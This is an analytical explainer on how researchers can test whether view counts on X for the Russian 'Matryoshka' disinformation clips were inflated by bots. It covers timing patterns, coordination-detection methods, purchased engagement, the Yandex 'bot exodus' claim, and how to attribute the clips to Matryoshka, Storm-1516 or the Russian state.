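### When the likes arrive

The likes may be false too. On the post that ISD tracked with Brandwatch, all the likes arrived in a single spike within an hour of publication. Maristany de las Casas writes that this would be extremely unlikely to happen organically. The graph's caption describes the spike more cautiously, as "consistent with possible inauthentic amplification".

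How unlikely this is depends on the number of likes, which ISD does not state. If likes arrive at the same pace as views, and each has a 45% chance of arriving in the first hour, five likes would all arrive in that hour about 2% of the time, which will happen regularly among hundreds of posts. For 20 likes, the chance would be around 1 in 9 million. Real likes are not fully independent, since one repost can bring several at once, so these figures make the pattern look less likely than it is. The conclusion would still be safe with a few hundred likes.

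If somebody supplied the likes along with the views, the ratio between them doesn't measure an audience's reaction. The 405 likes on the post with 110,200 views may include no real ones, in which case "one like per 272 views" overstates the response. Outsiders can't work out the true rate among real viewers.

Reposts can show the same kind of timing. ISD found signs of two separate bot networks on X in 2025. One made all its reposts of a given post within the same minute, and the other made one repost per minute for hours. A monitor looking for sudden jumps would miss the second pattern, but the pattern is too regular to come from real users. If people reposted at random at an average rate of one a minute, the chance of exactly one repost in each of ten consecutive minutes would be about 1 in 22,000.

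Researchers who have a list of the reposts can also check whether the same accounts appear repeatedly. *Attentional DoS* divides the number of reactions to a post by the number of different accounts that reacted. This ratio can exceed one without manipulation, because the same person may both repost and reply, so it is more useful to compare it with the ratios for other posts. The equivalent for views, the number of views per viewer, would probably show whether the view count is false, but only X could calculate it.

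### X compared with Bluesky

Antibot4Navalny found that the first four American posts, published on 10 September, had between 44,000 and 62,000 views on X, Internetua reported the next day. Similar clips on Bluesky, where the group saw no inflation, got at most one like or save each. In 2025, ISD had also found that the operation's Bluesky posts averaged less than one like and showed no sign of bots.

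This comparison is useful because the content stays roughly the same while the boosting changes. If the clips had real appeal, they should get some response on Bluesky too. The lack of any response there suggests that the videos attract almost nobody without boosting.

But the X figure counts views, while the Bluesky figure counts likes and saves. The report does not give the likes on X. At one like per 272 views, the four posts would have had roughly 160 to 230 likes each, far more than the one that Antibot4Navalny saw on Bluesky. A smaller audience could explain that gap. If only a hundredth as many people saw the clips on Bluesky, the same rate would predict about two likes there. Bluesky also has different users and chooses what to show them differently. The comparison is good evidence that the clips failed on Bluesky but only weak evidence that their views on X were false.

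The comparison would be stronger if it compared likes with likes and included, as a control, an ordinary video that a small account had posted on both platforms. The control would show how much of the gap comes from the platforms themselves.

The X totals are also unusually close together. View counts normally vary enormously, even between posts by one person, yet the highest of these four was only 1.4 times the lowest. The two German posts for which ISD published large counts are closer still, at 110,200 and 114,600 views. If somebody ordered a fixed number of views for each post, one would expect similar totals. Six posts are too few to establish this, and ISD chose its two as illustrations, but anyone with the full list of American posts could check it quickly.

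### Other explanations for a rise and a sudden stop

At least four things other than bots can push a view count up quickly and then leave it flat. The published figures are stronger evidence against some of them than others.

Paid promotion is the most serious alternative explanation. An advertiser sets a budget, and X shows the post until the money runs out, at which point the views stop. The ad experiment shows that such views can come with hardly any likes. It also shows that a fake account can advertise on X, since the researchers bought an ordinary fake account and set up the advertising tools themselves. An advertising campaign could therefore produce both signs that Bloomberg reported, the early stop and the lack of likes. The difference matters because X shows advertisements to real people, so an operation that had paid X for its views would have had an actual American audience.

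The most direct evidence of advertising would be a screenshot of the post with an advertising label, or X's billing records. Until either is available, cost gives a rough indication. In the NATO centre's experiment, a euro bought about 1,600 views through ads across the five platforms, compared with 15,600 fake views on X. At those rates, 200,000 views would cost around €126 through advertising and €13 from a seller of fake views, so bots would be the obvious choice for somebody who only wanted a high view count. Nobody has reported seeing the clips as advertisements, but this is only weak further evidence against advertising, because most people would have no reason to mention it.

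X may also have limited how widely it showed the posts. If it removed a post from feeds and search results after an hour but left it online, the post would then gain almost no new views. A monitor can test for this by searching for the exact caption from several accounts that don't follow the author. If the post is missing from the results while similar posts of the same age appear, X has probably restricted it. When posts of different ages all stop gaining views at the same moment, this suggests that X acted against them together. Stopping at similar totals suggests instead that someone's order for views was complete.

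Limited visibility explains why the views stopped, but not where the 200,000 before that came from. A real audience of that size would have left replies and reposts during the hour when the count was rising.

A suspension would have a more visible effect, because the counter disappears along with the post. If a monitoring tool keeps repeating the last figure it collected, the removal can look like a plateau. This matters because X removed 73% of the operation's posts in ISD's sample from the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first. Monitors can rule out a removal by noting at each reading whether the post is still online.

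X might instead have suspended the accounts that supplied the views. The post would then stay up but its view count would stop rising, which would itself be a sign of inflation. A drop in reposts at about the same time would support this explanation. One Matryoshka post that ISD captured in 2025 had few reposts left because X had already removed many of the apparent bots behind them.

Finally, a busy page could have embedded or linked to the post. Views of an embedded post don't count, but some readers of a popular news site might click through to X. A link beneath a popular post on X could also bring visitors, and the operation does place such links. Monitors can search for the post's address, find the pages that link to it and compare their publication times with the rise in views. Visits from a link should also decline gradually as the page loses readers, rather than stop all at once.

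A fault in X's counter could produce several of these patterns, for example if the company added views in large batches. Researchers can check for this by reading the counters of some ordinary posts at the same times. If those counters also jump and freeze, the counter is at fault.

### Combining the signs

Each of these tests gives false alarms on its own, because many real posts rise quickly, advertisements get few likes, obscure posts level off early and new accounts have hardly any followers. Maristany de las Casas's advice to combine indicators therefore applies here too. The article treats lopsided engagement as only one of many signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while hiding who they are or that they are connected.

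Combining signs of a false count works best when they would have different innocent causes. If views and likes both stop early, that is effectively one piece of evidence, because anything that stops people seeing a post, such as a restriction by X, will stop both. A frozen counter and a tiny following are closer to independent. So are a frozen counter and a set of posts with nearly identical totals, since a restriction or a stray link would not normally make the totals match.

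ISD's published examples don't fully follow its own advice. In the article, ISD presents the ratio, the nine-to-114,600 rise and the spike in likes as separate examples, without a complete record for any one post. It also doesn't say how many of the 269 posts had each sign. The evidence is enough to show that somebody inflated the engagement on some of the German posts, but it doesn't support a figure for the whole campaign.

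The American evidence is better in that two of the signs, frozen counts and missing likes, appear in the same group of clips, according to Meduza's summary. But advertising would produce both signs, and the American evidence is worse in that the public summaries include no follower counts or minute-by-minute readings that could rule advertising out. Bots are still the most likely explanation, because Antibot4Navalny judges that the network inflates its figures and because of what ISD observed of the same operation a few weeks earlier. A single well-documented American post would make the case much stronger.

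### What an investigator should record

A good record starts with the first readings, because the most useful part of the curve is over within two or three hours. Pfeffer and colleagues read their first set of tweets about every 19 seconds and their second about every 40 seconds. They needed that detail to locate a peak 72 seconds after posting. A monitor who only wants to detect a jump and a plateau can manage with less, and since X's counter can lag by a minute, reading it more often than that adds little. A workable schedule would be:

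| Age of the post | Interval between readings | What the readings can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | 1 minute | A sudden jump, or reposts at fixed intervals |
| 30 minutes to 3 hours | 5 minutes | When growth slows or stops |
| 3 to 24 hours | 30 minutes | Whether growth resumes, and the one-day total |
| Days 2 and 3, then weekly to week 4 | One reading each time | Views, likes or reposts that X later removes |

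That comes to about 100 readings per post on the first day, which is easy for a script but too many to do by hand for more than a post or two. To start in time, monitors could watch known accounts during the operation's busiest hours.

The later readings are useful because genuine view counts shouldn't fall. In the 2023 study, no tweet had fewer views after three days than after one. X removes a lot of fake engagement, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that only 43% of what they bought there remained after four weeks. That figure covers several kinds of engagement, so it is unclear how often X subtracts false views. A drop of tens of thousands in a post's view count would be among the best evidence of inflation an outsider could get.

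A slow rise does not prove that a post's views are real, either. In the same experiment, sellers delivered an average of about 77% of the fake engagement across all the platforms within 72 hours. If someone spread 200,000 false views over three days, the curve would look much more natural than the ones Bloomberg described, and the first-hour test would miss it.

Each reading should include the time to the second, the exact number of views if the monitor can get it, and the numbers of likes, reposts, quotes and replies. It should also include the author's follower count, whether the post was online, whether it appeared in search results, and any advertising label. A screenshot or archived copy lets other people check the figures. If the monitoring tool groups its data by hour or by day, the record should include the interval, because a one-hour bar can make likes that arrived over 50 minutes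 look like a single burst.

The monitor should follow comparison posts on the same schedule, such as political videos that other small accounts posted within the same few minutes, along with a few labelled advertisements. These would provide the current baseline that the 2023 study no longer can, and show how an ordinary advertising campaign on X begins and ends.

If a monitor finds a post late, the record should give the post's age at the first reading. A post found after six hours would grow by only another 5% under the half-life formula but by about 32% under the logarithmic curve, so a flat view count from then on is ambiguous. The monitor can still note the ratios and the follower count. The most urgent task then is to save the list of accounts that reposted the clip, since X may suspend them before anyone checks what else they promote.

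## Tracing the accounts that supply the false views

X publishes how many views a post has but not which accounts viewed it. A monitor may therefore have good reason to think a clip has 100,000 false views but be unable to identify any of the accounts that supplied them.

The published evidence on the American clips does not overcome this obstacle. In September, Antibot4Navalny identified accounts that posted the clips, but The Insider's article about them does not cover where the views came from. According to public retellings, Bloomberg's October report added the pattern in the counts. The passage that Political Wire quotes does not name any accounts, give the number of bots or explain how anyone found them. Bots probably inflated the counts, but the published evidence does not show that researchers have found those bots.

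### What outsiders can trace

X shows which account made each repost, quote and reply. It made likes private in June 2024, so anyone can see how many likes a post has, but only the post's author can see who liked it. This limited what DFRLab could trace that November. It could inspect the accounts that had reposted some of the election-fraud videos, but for the post with 291 likes and no replies or reposts, it reported only the number of likes.

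A monitor therefore has to start with the visible engagement and hope that the same supplier provided the views. This is plausible because sellers often bundle views with likes, comments and followers. But an order for views alone leaves no public account names, and the American clips had almost no reposts to trace.

Pooling reposts from many clips helps show whether the same accounts recur. Sixty clips with three reposts each would give 180 reposts. If 180 different accounts made them, they could be stray users, but if the same ten accounts made them all, those ten are worth investigating.

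The timing of the reposts can then connect them to the views. If the view counter jumps in the same minute as the ten accounts repost a clip, and this happens on clip after clip, the reposts and the views probably came from the same order, unless the accounts have enough followers to have brought in the views themselves.

### How to find accounts that act together

In coordination detection, researchers collect the accounts that acted on each post, link the pairs that keep acting on the same posts, and look for groups with unusually many links.

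In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) link two accounts when both repost the same post within a set time window. The strength of the link is the number of different posts that both repost within that window. Louvain, a standard algorithm, then divides the network into groups whose members have more links to one another than chance would produce.

Counting the posts that two accounts have both shared gives viral and obscure posts equal weight, although two strangers are far more likely to share the same viral post. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, correct for this by giving rare items more weight. For reposts, they compare which accounts each user reposts and how often, without a time window, and keep only the most similar pairs of users.

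A small example shows how a time window and a rarity weight work together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a monitor has collected reposts by 10,000 accounts. A simple weight for each post is:

ln(*N*/*n*)

Here *N* is the number of accounts in the collection and *n* is the number that reposted the post.

| Post (invented) | Accounts that reposted it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka clip 1 | 20 | 6.2 |
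| Matryoshka clip 2 | 25 | 6.0 |
| Cryptocurrency advertisement | 40 | 5.5 |
| Well-known senator's statement | 5,000 | 0.7 |

The score for a pair of accounts is the sum of the weights of the posts that both reposted within the window. The next table compares a one-minute window with a one-day window.

| Pair (invented) | Posts shared within one minute | Score, one minute | Score, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
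| A and B | Clip 1, clip 2, advertisement | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| A and C | Clip 1, advertisement | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| B and C | Clip 1, advertisement | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| D and E | Senator's statement | 0.7 | 6.9 |

D and E also reposted clip 1, but four hours apart, so that match counts only in the longer window. If the monitor drops every link below 10, accounts A, B and C remain connected and D and E disappear. With a threshold of 5 and a one-day window, D and E would remain, although they may just be two people who came across the same clip.

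In a larger collection, the monitor might be left with a group of 12 accounts in which 60 of the 66 possible pairs are linked. A group that dense is unusual, because people who only share an interest rarely all repost the same obscure posts at the same moments.

A single match means little, but repeated matches between the same two accounts are suspicious. The 20 reposts of clip 1 make 190 pairs. If all 20 came at random times within one hour, about six pairs would be less than a minute apart. But if two accounts each reposted clip 1, clip 2 and the advertisement at random times within an hour of publication, they would be less than a minute apart on all three only about once in 28,000 cases.

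### Choosing the window and the threshold

Panayiotou and colleagues tested time windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 datasets from known influence operations, where they could check the results against lists of the accounts involved. With short windows, the groups they found often consisted almost entirely of accounts on those lists. Longer windows brought in more ordinary users who had reposted the same material.

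Short windows worked well only for some operations. Even small windows revealed groups made up mostly of known accounts in over 80% of the periods examined in the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria datasets, but almost never did in the Armenia and Venezuela-1 datasets. The researchers calculated precision (the share of a group's members that belonged to the operation) only for periods with at least one such group, so a monitor who starts without a list of known accounts should expect less clear results.

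ISD found two repost networks around Matryoshka in 2025. One made all its reposts within the same minute, so a one-minute window would easily catch it. The other made a repost every minute for hours. A one-minute window would mostly miss that network, because each account was about a minute away from its nearest neighbour, but a 15-minute window would link each account to more than a dozen others. It therefore helps to run the search with several windows and note which groups appear in each.

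Overlapping the windows made little difference in the tests. Overlap should help when one account reposts just before a window ends and another reposts just after. But Panayiotou and colleagues already merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which may have solved most of that problem.

Researchers also have no agreed threshold for dropping weak links. Elmas and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.001% of links. One of the methods in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) instead keeps links whose strength is at least the average plus one standard deviation, rounded up. With a stricter threshold, researchers wrongly flag fewer people but also find fewer bots. Elmas and colleagues narrowed 1.5 million accounts that posted about the war to 541 accounts in 11 groups.

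Their procedure would probably find nothing around the American clips. Before comparing accounts, it discards items that fewer than five accounts share, and then accounts that share fewer than five different items, so posts with almost no reposts would drop out at the start. Anyone monitoring Matryoshka would have to lower these limits and accept more false alarms, or add data from the operation's campaigns that drew more reposts.

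### Groups that only look like bots

Coordination alone doesn't prove deception, because protest movements and charities also coordinate. In Elmas and colleagues' data, three of the 11 groups accounted for all the widely shared misleading claims. The other eight were mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

The accounts in one group had all posted the same sentence about civilians in war, with a link to a ceasefire campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. The researchers suspect that bots may have promoted a real organisation's campaign, because the accounts had posted almost nothing else of their own and reposted heavily. On its own, the identical wording would look like supporters using a suggested text.

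Fan groups can produce an even stronger pattern. Fans turn on notifications for a star's account and repost everything within seconds, and some agree on a time to push a hashtag. The Matryoshka clips use the faces of people who have such fans, and some of those fans may have reposted a clip because they believed it. In a follow-back ring, users agree to follow and repost one another to gain followers. Weighting by rarity does not remove fan groups or follow-back rings, because few outsiders repost their material.

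An account's posts and interactions usually help show whether it is a fan, a member of a follow-back ring or a hired bot. Fans mostly post about one star or a few related ones, and talk to each other. Members of a follow-back ring repost one another. Hired bots are more likely to promote strangers who have nothing in common and never reply to them. An account that reposts a fake CNN clip, a cryptocurrency scheme and an advertisement for a shop within the same hour probably has several customers.

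Names sometimes show that accounts belong to the same network. In The World's *Meet Antibot4Navalny* (2024), a leader of the group says it examined bots from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Bots aimed at the United States had names beginning with D, those aimed at France with J, and those aimed at Germany with R. This pattern is obvious in a list of several hundred names but can't be seen from a single profile.

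Creation dates can help in the same way, if dozens of accounts in a group were created within the same few days. But an old account is not necessarily genuine. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that tracks Russian and Chinese influence on X, finds that operators are reusing old accounts for new campaigns. One account created in 2024 shared a video attacking Armenia's prime minister during the country's elections. More of the pro-Russian accounts now also stop posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep.

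Profile pictures have become less useful for identifying bots. Researchers can still search for the original of a stolen photo, but an AI-generated face has no original to find. Nor does an AI-generated face prove that an account is a bot, because some real users prefer one to a photo of themselves.

Software can sort accounts faster than people can, but it makes errors. Two Six Technologies reports an average precision of 86% for its models, so about 140 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. Its method would also miss many of Matryoshka's posting accounts, because the company excludes throwaway accounts that promote a single story. An investigator should check each account by hand before publishing its name.

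### The network that DFRLab found in 2024

The best-documented case of accounts amplifying this operation comes from DFRLab and covers the last two days of the 2024 presidential campaign. The accounts that posted the election-fraud videos had no posting history, while the accounts that boosted them had long ones, which suggests that the two groups came from different sources.

DFRLab began by examining the accounts that made the reposts. Besides promoting cryptocurrency, these accounts had shared two items about the Philippines: a deepfake of President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos taking drugs and an image of a scholar who defends China's claims in the South China Sea. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had attributed both to a covert Chinese campaign. The accounts also promoted posts about Young Kim, a Republican congresswoman from California, and reposted Chinese-language advertisements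 for fake engagement.

The shared reposts are good evidence that somebody ran these accounts as a group, but the evidence that the group was Chinese is more mixed. The Philippine items show that it had promoted Chinese propaganda, but a hired network would do that for any paying customer. The advertisements suggest a seller who does business in Chinese. DFRLab treats them as a further sign of the network's origin, but they are equally a sign that its services were for sale.

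DFRLab concluded that Russian and Chinese actors might be cooperating, but said it had no evidence that the two governments coordinated the campaign. The actors could also have bought from the same seller without knowing about each other.

The same caution would apply if the accounts boosting the 2026 clips turned out to be Russian, because most of a Russian seller's customers may have no connection with the state. The accounts' origin is evidence about the operator only if something else links them to the operator, such as a payment or a login from a shared device.

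### Amplification for hire

The NATO centre's latest buying experiment shows how easily an operation could buy fake engagement. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement for 126 of their own non-political posts on seven platforms. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. They put the total at over 100,000 units, presumably including followers, and traced this engagement to 30,011 accounts, an average of little more than three units each.

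Prices on X suggest that sellers reuse their accounts. A fake account cost about 1.3 euro cents, so 200,000 new accounts would cost around €2,600. But at the prices in the experiment, 200,000 views cost about €13, the price of roughly 1,000 accounts. Sellers would lose money if they used a new account for every view, so each account must load the same post many times, serve many customers, or both.

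The cost would hardly matter to a state-backed operation. If each of the 269 German posts in ISD's sample had received 115,000 false views, which is unlikely, the whole campaign would have cost about €2,000.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also looked at what else the accounts promoted. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material. On X, some of the bots had reposted criticism of the Biden administration and the Democratic Party, as well as posts that portrayed China's military as superior to America's.

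The histories of the accounts that boost Matryoshka's clips may not identify its operator. Even if those accounts also attacked Democrats elsewhere, the same operation would not necessarily be behind both. Accounts that a NATO-linked research centre had hired to promote harmless posts also attacked Democrats. A monitor who relied only on shared amplifiers might wrongly link the centre to Beijing, because the same accounts promoted its test posts and pro-China posts.

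A channel can also receive false engagement without ordering it. In September 2026, several independent Russian news outlets, including Meduza, saw a sudden rise in subscribers to their Telegram channels in what looked like a bot attack. Meduza's *Russian Telegram channels are suddenly gaining thousands of suspicious new followers* (2026) reports that nobody knows who is behind it.

Someone connected with Matryoshka probably bought the views for its clips, because the views arrived so quickly. The German post went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes, so whoever ordered them probably knew in advance when and where the video would appear. The operators or a contractor working for them could have placed the order, but an outsider would find it difficult to do this repeatedly.

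Payments might identify the customer, but they are hard to trace. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined the ten cryptocurrency payments from the experiment and could reliably trace only four to a seller. The other six passed through payment services that pool their customers' money. The investigators already knew who had paid in the experiment, but in Matryoshka's case they would have to work back from a seller's account to an unknown buyer.

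That buyer would also be one of many customers. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments to one address since September 2023. The seller's business was brisk in 2024, an election year, and fell sharply afterwards. This pattern is consistent with demand for political amplification, but the payments do not show what the customers bought.

### The Yandex episode

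Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, the technology company best known for its search engine. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts run from Russia had suddenly gone quiet in several Western political communities, including supporters of Donald Trump, the German AfD and the British party Reform UK. Many people believed this a few days before Bloomberg's report.

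The evidence was mostly a chart from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart was genuine, but it does not count social media accounts. Nearly all of that automated traffic comes from crawlers, which engineers also call "bots" and which visit websites so that a search engine can index them.

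The story still spread widely. Heer (2026), in *The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus*, lists the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the historian Timothy Snyder among those who promoted it. According to DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted it. Renée DiResta, who used to study such operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes that much of the supposed confirmation came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant.

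Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claim by counting accounts and posts. Graphika, which maps online communities, had been following the relevant ones since before the strikes. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD communities published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. This 4% fall was small, given that the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next.

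Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a second chart, which seemed to show activity around the AfD dropping by 30% and then 56%. The chart didn't name a platform or a source. A 56% drop from the previous Sunday would have left about 18,500 posts in Graphika's data, but Graphika counted more than twice that many.

Graphika found that none of the communities named in the claims had lost their active accounts or their most frequent posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces. These figures rule out a mass disappearance, but activity normally varies so much that a dozen bots could stop posting unnoticed.

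Neither Graphika's counts nor Cloudflare's chart could show what happened to the accounts that inflate Matryoshka's views, because an account that only loads posts publishes nothing and would be missing from both. The right test would be to compare the view counts of Matryoshka clips from before, during and after the strikes. If new clips kept appearing but their view counts stayed near zero, that would suggest the views had depended on Yandex or on something else that failed at the same time.

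A lack of new clips would be much weaker evidence. The strikes ended on a weekend, and ISD's German sample contained no weekend posts, so an observer on 10 and 11 October could easily have mistaken the operation's normal weekend break for the effect of a drone strike.

### What X's restrictions prevent

To detect coordination, a monitor has to collect the reposts of hundreds of posts and the histories of all the accounts that made them, preferably within days, because X removes many of the accounts quickly. After five weeks, 82% of the accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues had identified on X were gone.

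Free access to the API once made this practical for volunteers. When The World published its interview in July 2024, the Antibot4Navalny leader had gone several months without working on exposing new groups of bots or building automatic detectors. Researchers can still open profiles one at a time, but this works much better for small investigations of accounts they already suspect than for finding an unknown network. They also struggle to collect the ordinary accounts they need for comparison, which makes it difficult to tell whether a pattern is unusual.

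Twitter used to share some of its own findings too. On 26 October 2022, it gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that were targeting that year's midterms. Its staff had linked the networks to China and Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta contrasts this with X's 2026 announcement that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Some 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not explain what the rest had done or how much engagement any of the accounts received.

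### What X's logs could establish

X could settle several of these points with records only it holds. It could count views per account, separate advertising from other views, and check whether the same accounts had loaded the operation's earlier clips.

X could also use its logs to judge whether the viewing accounts belonged to the operation or to a seller. It can see IP addresses (the network addresses from which people connect), devices and login patterns. If the posting accounts and the viewing accounts regularly logged in from the same devices, the same people probably controlled both. If the viewing accounts had no such link and were mostly active on cryptocurrency posts, a hired service would be more likely.

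Even X would not necessarily learn who was in charge. DiResta writes that technical signals of this kind sometimes made Twitter confident that a network operated from China, but did not always show who ran it or whether the government directed it. An operator can also route connections through another country. If the views came from a hired service, X's logs would point to the seller. The seller's order records would be more direct evidence of who had paid.

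## Linking the posts to Matryoshka and Matryoshka to Russia

A seller's order records would identify a customer, but that customer might be a contractor or a front company. Linking that customer to the Russian government would take more evidence. Attribution, a reasoned judgement about who is behind an activity, usually depends on several such steps, so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them.

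Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the American clips are Matryoshka's. If they are, the analyst is 90% sure that Russians run the operation and, if so, 80% sure that those Russians work for the state. Multiplying the three gives a 68% chance that the Russian state is behind the clips. If the analyst is 80% sure that, in that case, the same people ordered the false views, the chance that both claims are true is 55%. These percentages are invented, but they show how fast confidence drops even when each step is likely.

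The published evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

| Step | Best published evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The first American posts belong to Matryoshka | Antibot4Navalny's match of the posting accounts | Fairly strong, but outsiders can't check it |
| People working in Russian produce the posts | A Russian abbreviation in a Spanish post | Moderate |
| Those people work for the Russian state | Targets in several countries that suit Moscow | Limited |
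| The operators, or someone close to them, ordered the false views | How soon the views arrived after publication | Moderate, with nothing to identify the buyer |

### From the posts to Matryoshka

An imitator could copy the look of the posts or reuse one of the operation's clips. A match between two clips would be much stronger evidence of a link if the later post contained something the earlier one lacked, such as a few extra seconds of the doctored footage or a sharper copy, because only someone with the original file could supply that.

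This leaves Antibot4Navalny's account matches as the main evidence. The Insider writes that the links it received confirm that the accounts belong to the network, but doesn't explain what kind of match the group made. If an account posted the fake Merz videos on 1 September and a fake CNN clip on 10 September, that would be close to conclusive, because anyone else would have had to buy or hijack it in between. If an account was only created in the same week as known Matryoshka accounts, the link would be much weaker, because a wholesaler can sell one batch to several customers.

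The same group may also have measured the views. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number; the Desks Split on the Crowd Behind* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, reports that the news site Moneycontrol credits Antibot4Navalny's researchers with finding that the view counts jumped and then froze. If so, a mistake in this small volunteer project's list of accounts would affect both the identification of the posts and the measurement of their views.

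### Telling Matryoshka from Storm-1516

A clip that is certainly Russian may still not be Matryoshka's. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson attributed the fake video of 20 October about James Talarico to Storm-1516, another Russian operation, and the case shows how investigators tell the two operations apart.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes how the video spread. Somebody set up an X account in September under a real man's name and photo, then waited a month before posting. In the video, a supposed former student says that Talarico, who used to teach English in San Antonio, assaulted him in 2012. Fifteen bots shared it at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The man whose name and photo were used told Lead Stories that he was not the person in the video, and the San Antonio police have no report of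 an assault.

The next day, Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 with "high confidence". Storm-1516 had used the same story in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026), an Associated Press report, Darren Linvill of Clemson says that accounts sharing the recent videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 content. The report also covers a second fake, about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Linvill thinks the network likely produced both videos.

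An account's sharing history is good evidence only if the account is selective. Linvill told Michigan Public (2024) that Storm-1516 had started relying on real people, rather than bots or fake accounts, to spread its videos. A real partisan who shares every damaging story about Democrats will eventually share some from Storm-1516, and would share a copycat's video just as readily. The histories of the fifteen bots that shared the Talarico video immediately are therefore more informative than those of the accounts that shared it later.

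The two operations differ in several ways that help investigators separate them:

| | Matryoshka | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical video | A short news clip or celebrity message with a copied logo | A staged accusation by an invented or impersonated witness |
| Where it first appears | Often an account with few posts or followers | An account with a stolen identity, or a fake local news site |
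| How it spreads | The operation tags newsrooms or asks them to check the claim | Bots share it, then larger real accounts pick it up |
| Views on X in October 2026 | Up to 200,000 in an hour, then no growth | Over 500,000 by the next day and over 1.3 million by 23 October |

Storm-1516's route can reach a large audience. A 2024 video that falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run first appeared on the website of an invented San Francisco television station. According to Salon, it then drew 7 million views on X.

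The growth in views is another useful test, because a count that stops rising after an hour fits Matryoshka better than one that keeps rising. If both October figures refer to the same post, its count rose about 2.6-fold after the first day, when most posts have almost stopped growing. That fits a video that new people kept finding and sharing, although some of the views could still have been purchased.

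None of these differences is reliable by itself. The Brown video imitates a newscast, a format more typical of Matryoshka. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated or altered both this video and the one about Talarico, but both operations use AI. The target doesn't identify the operation either. Shalev reported in September that Matryoshka was already naming Talarico and Jon Ossoff in its clips, a month before Storm-1516's video appeared.

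Confusing the two operations would also make Matryoshka's link to the Russian state look stronger than it is, because investigators have better evidence about who is behind Storm-1516. Some of the websites that carried Storm-1516's videos belong to a network that NewsGuard and the New York Times traced to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. Michigan Public cites a Washington Post report that a European intelligence agency obtained documents showing that Dougan works directly with Russian military intelligence. Dougan denies working for the Russian government. The documents concern Dougan, but similar ones would be the best evidence about Matryoshka too.

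### A Russian abbreviation in a Spanish post

The most specific sign that Matryoshka's staff work in Russian is a mistake in the German campaign. Maristany de las Casas found a Spanish-language post about a Free Democratic Party candidate in Saxony-Anhalt. Germans abbreviate the party's name to FDP, but the post called it the "SvDP", a transliteration of the Russian abbreviation, СвДП.

Those letters make sense only if the writer started from a language like Russian. The party's Russian name is *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, which Russian writers shorten to СвДП, or SvDP in the Latin alphabet. They keep two letters of *svobodnaya* ("free") because SDP would look like the Social Democrats. A writer who started from German or English would have seen FDP, and one who translated the name into Spanish might have written PDL, for *Partido Democrático Libre*.

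Most likely, somebody wrote the text in Russian, or took it from a Russian source, and software translated it into Spanish without recognising the abbreviation. Ukrainian would have left different letters, because its word for "free" in the party's name is *vilna*. Bulgarian could have produced the same letters, but nothing else about the operation points to Bulgaria.

Someone who wanted to frame Russia could have planted the error, but this would have been an odd place to put it. Only seven of the 269 posts were in Spanish, and a reader would have to know the Russian name of a small German party to notice. The campaign's other mistakes, such as pairing a caption about one candidate with a video about another, look like carelessness and don't point to any country.

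The error suggests that the writer used Russian, but it doesn't show where they were. Millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany speak Russian, and a contractor could hire any of them. The error also appears in only one post. If monitors found other Russian abbreviations in the Hungarian, Armenian or American material, they could be more confident that the operation's staff normally write in Russian.

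The American clips contain a weaker clue of this kind. According to The Insider, the clips accuse Democrats of supporting "the Zelensky regime". Russian officials routinely call Ukraine's government a "regime", but some of its Western critics do too, so an American could have written the line.

### Moscow hours

In Moscow time, which is one hour ahead of Central European Summer Time, the posts ISD analysed appeared between 10:00 and 22:00, and the busiest period ran from 16:00 to 19:59. This schedule would fit an office in Moscow that prepares posts earlier in the day and publishes them in the afternoon and evening, but it would also fit offices in many other places.

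| City | All posts | Busiest period |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 09:00–21:00 | 15:00–18:59 |
| Moscow, Helsinki, Bucharest, Istanbul | 10:00–22:00 | 16:00–19:59 |
| New York | 03:00–15:00 | 09:00–12:59 |
| Beijing | 15:00–03:00 | 21:00–00:59 |

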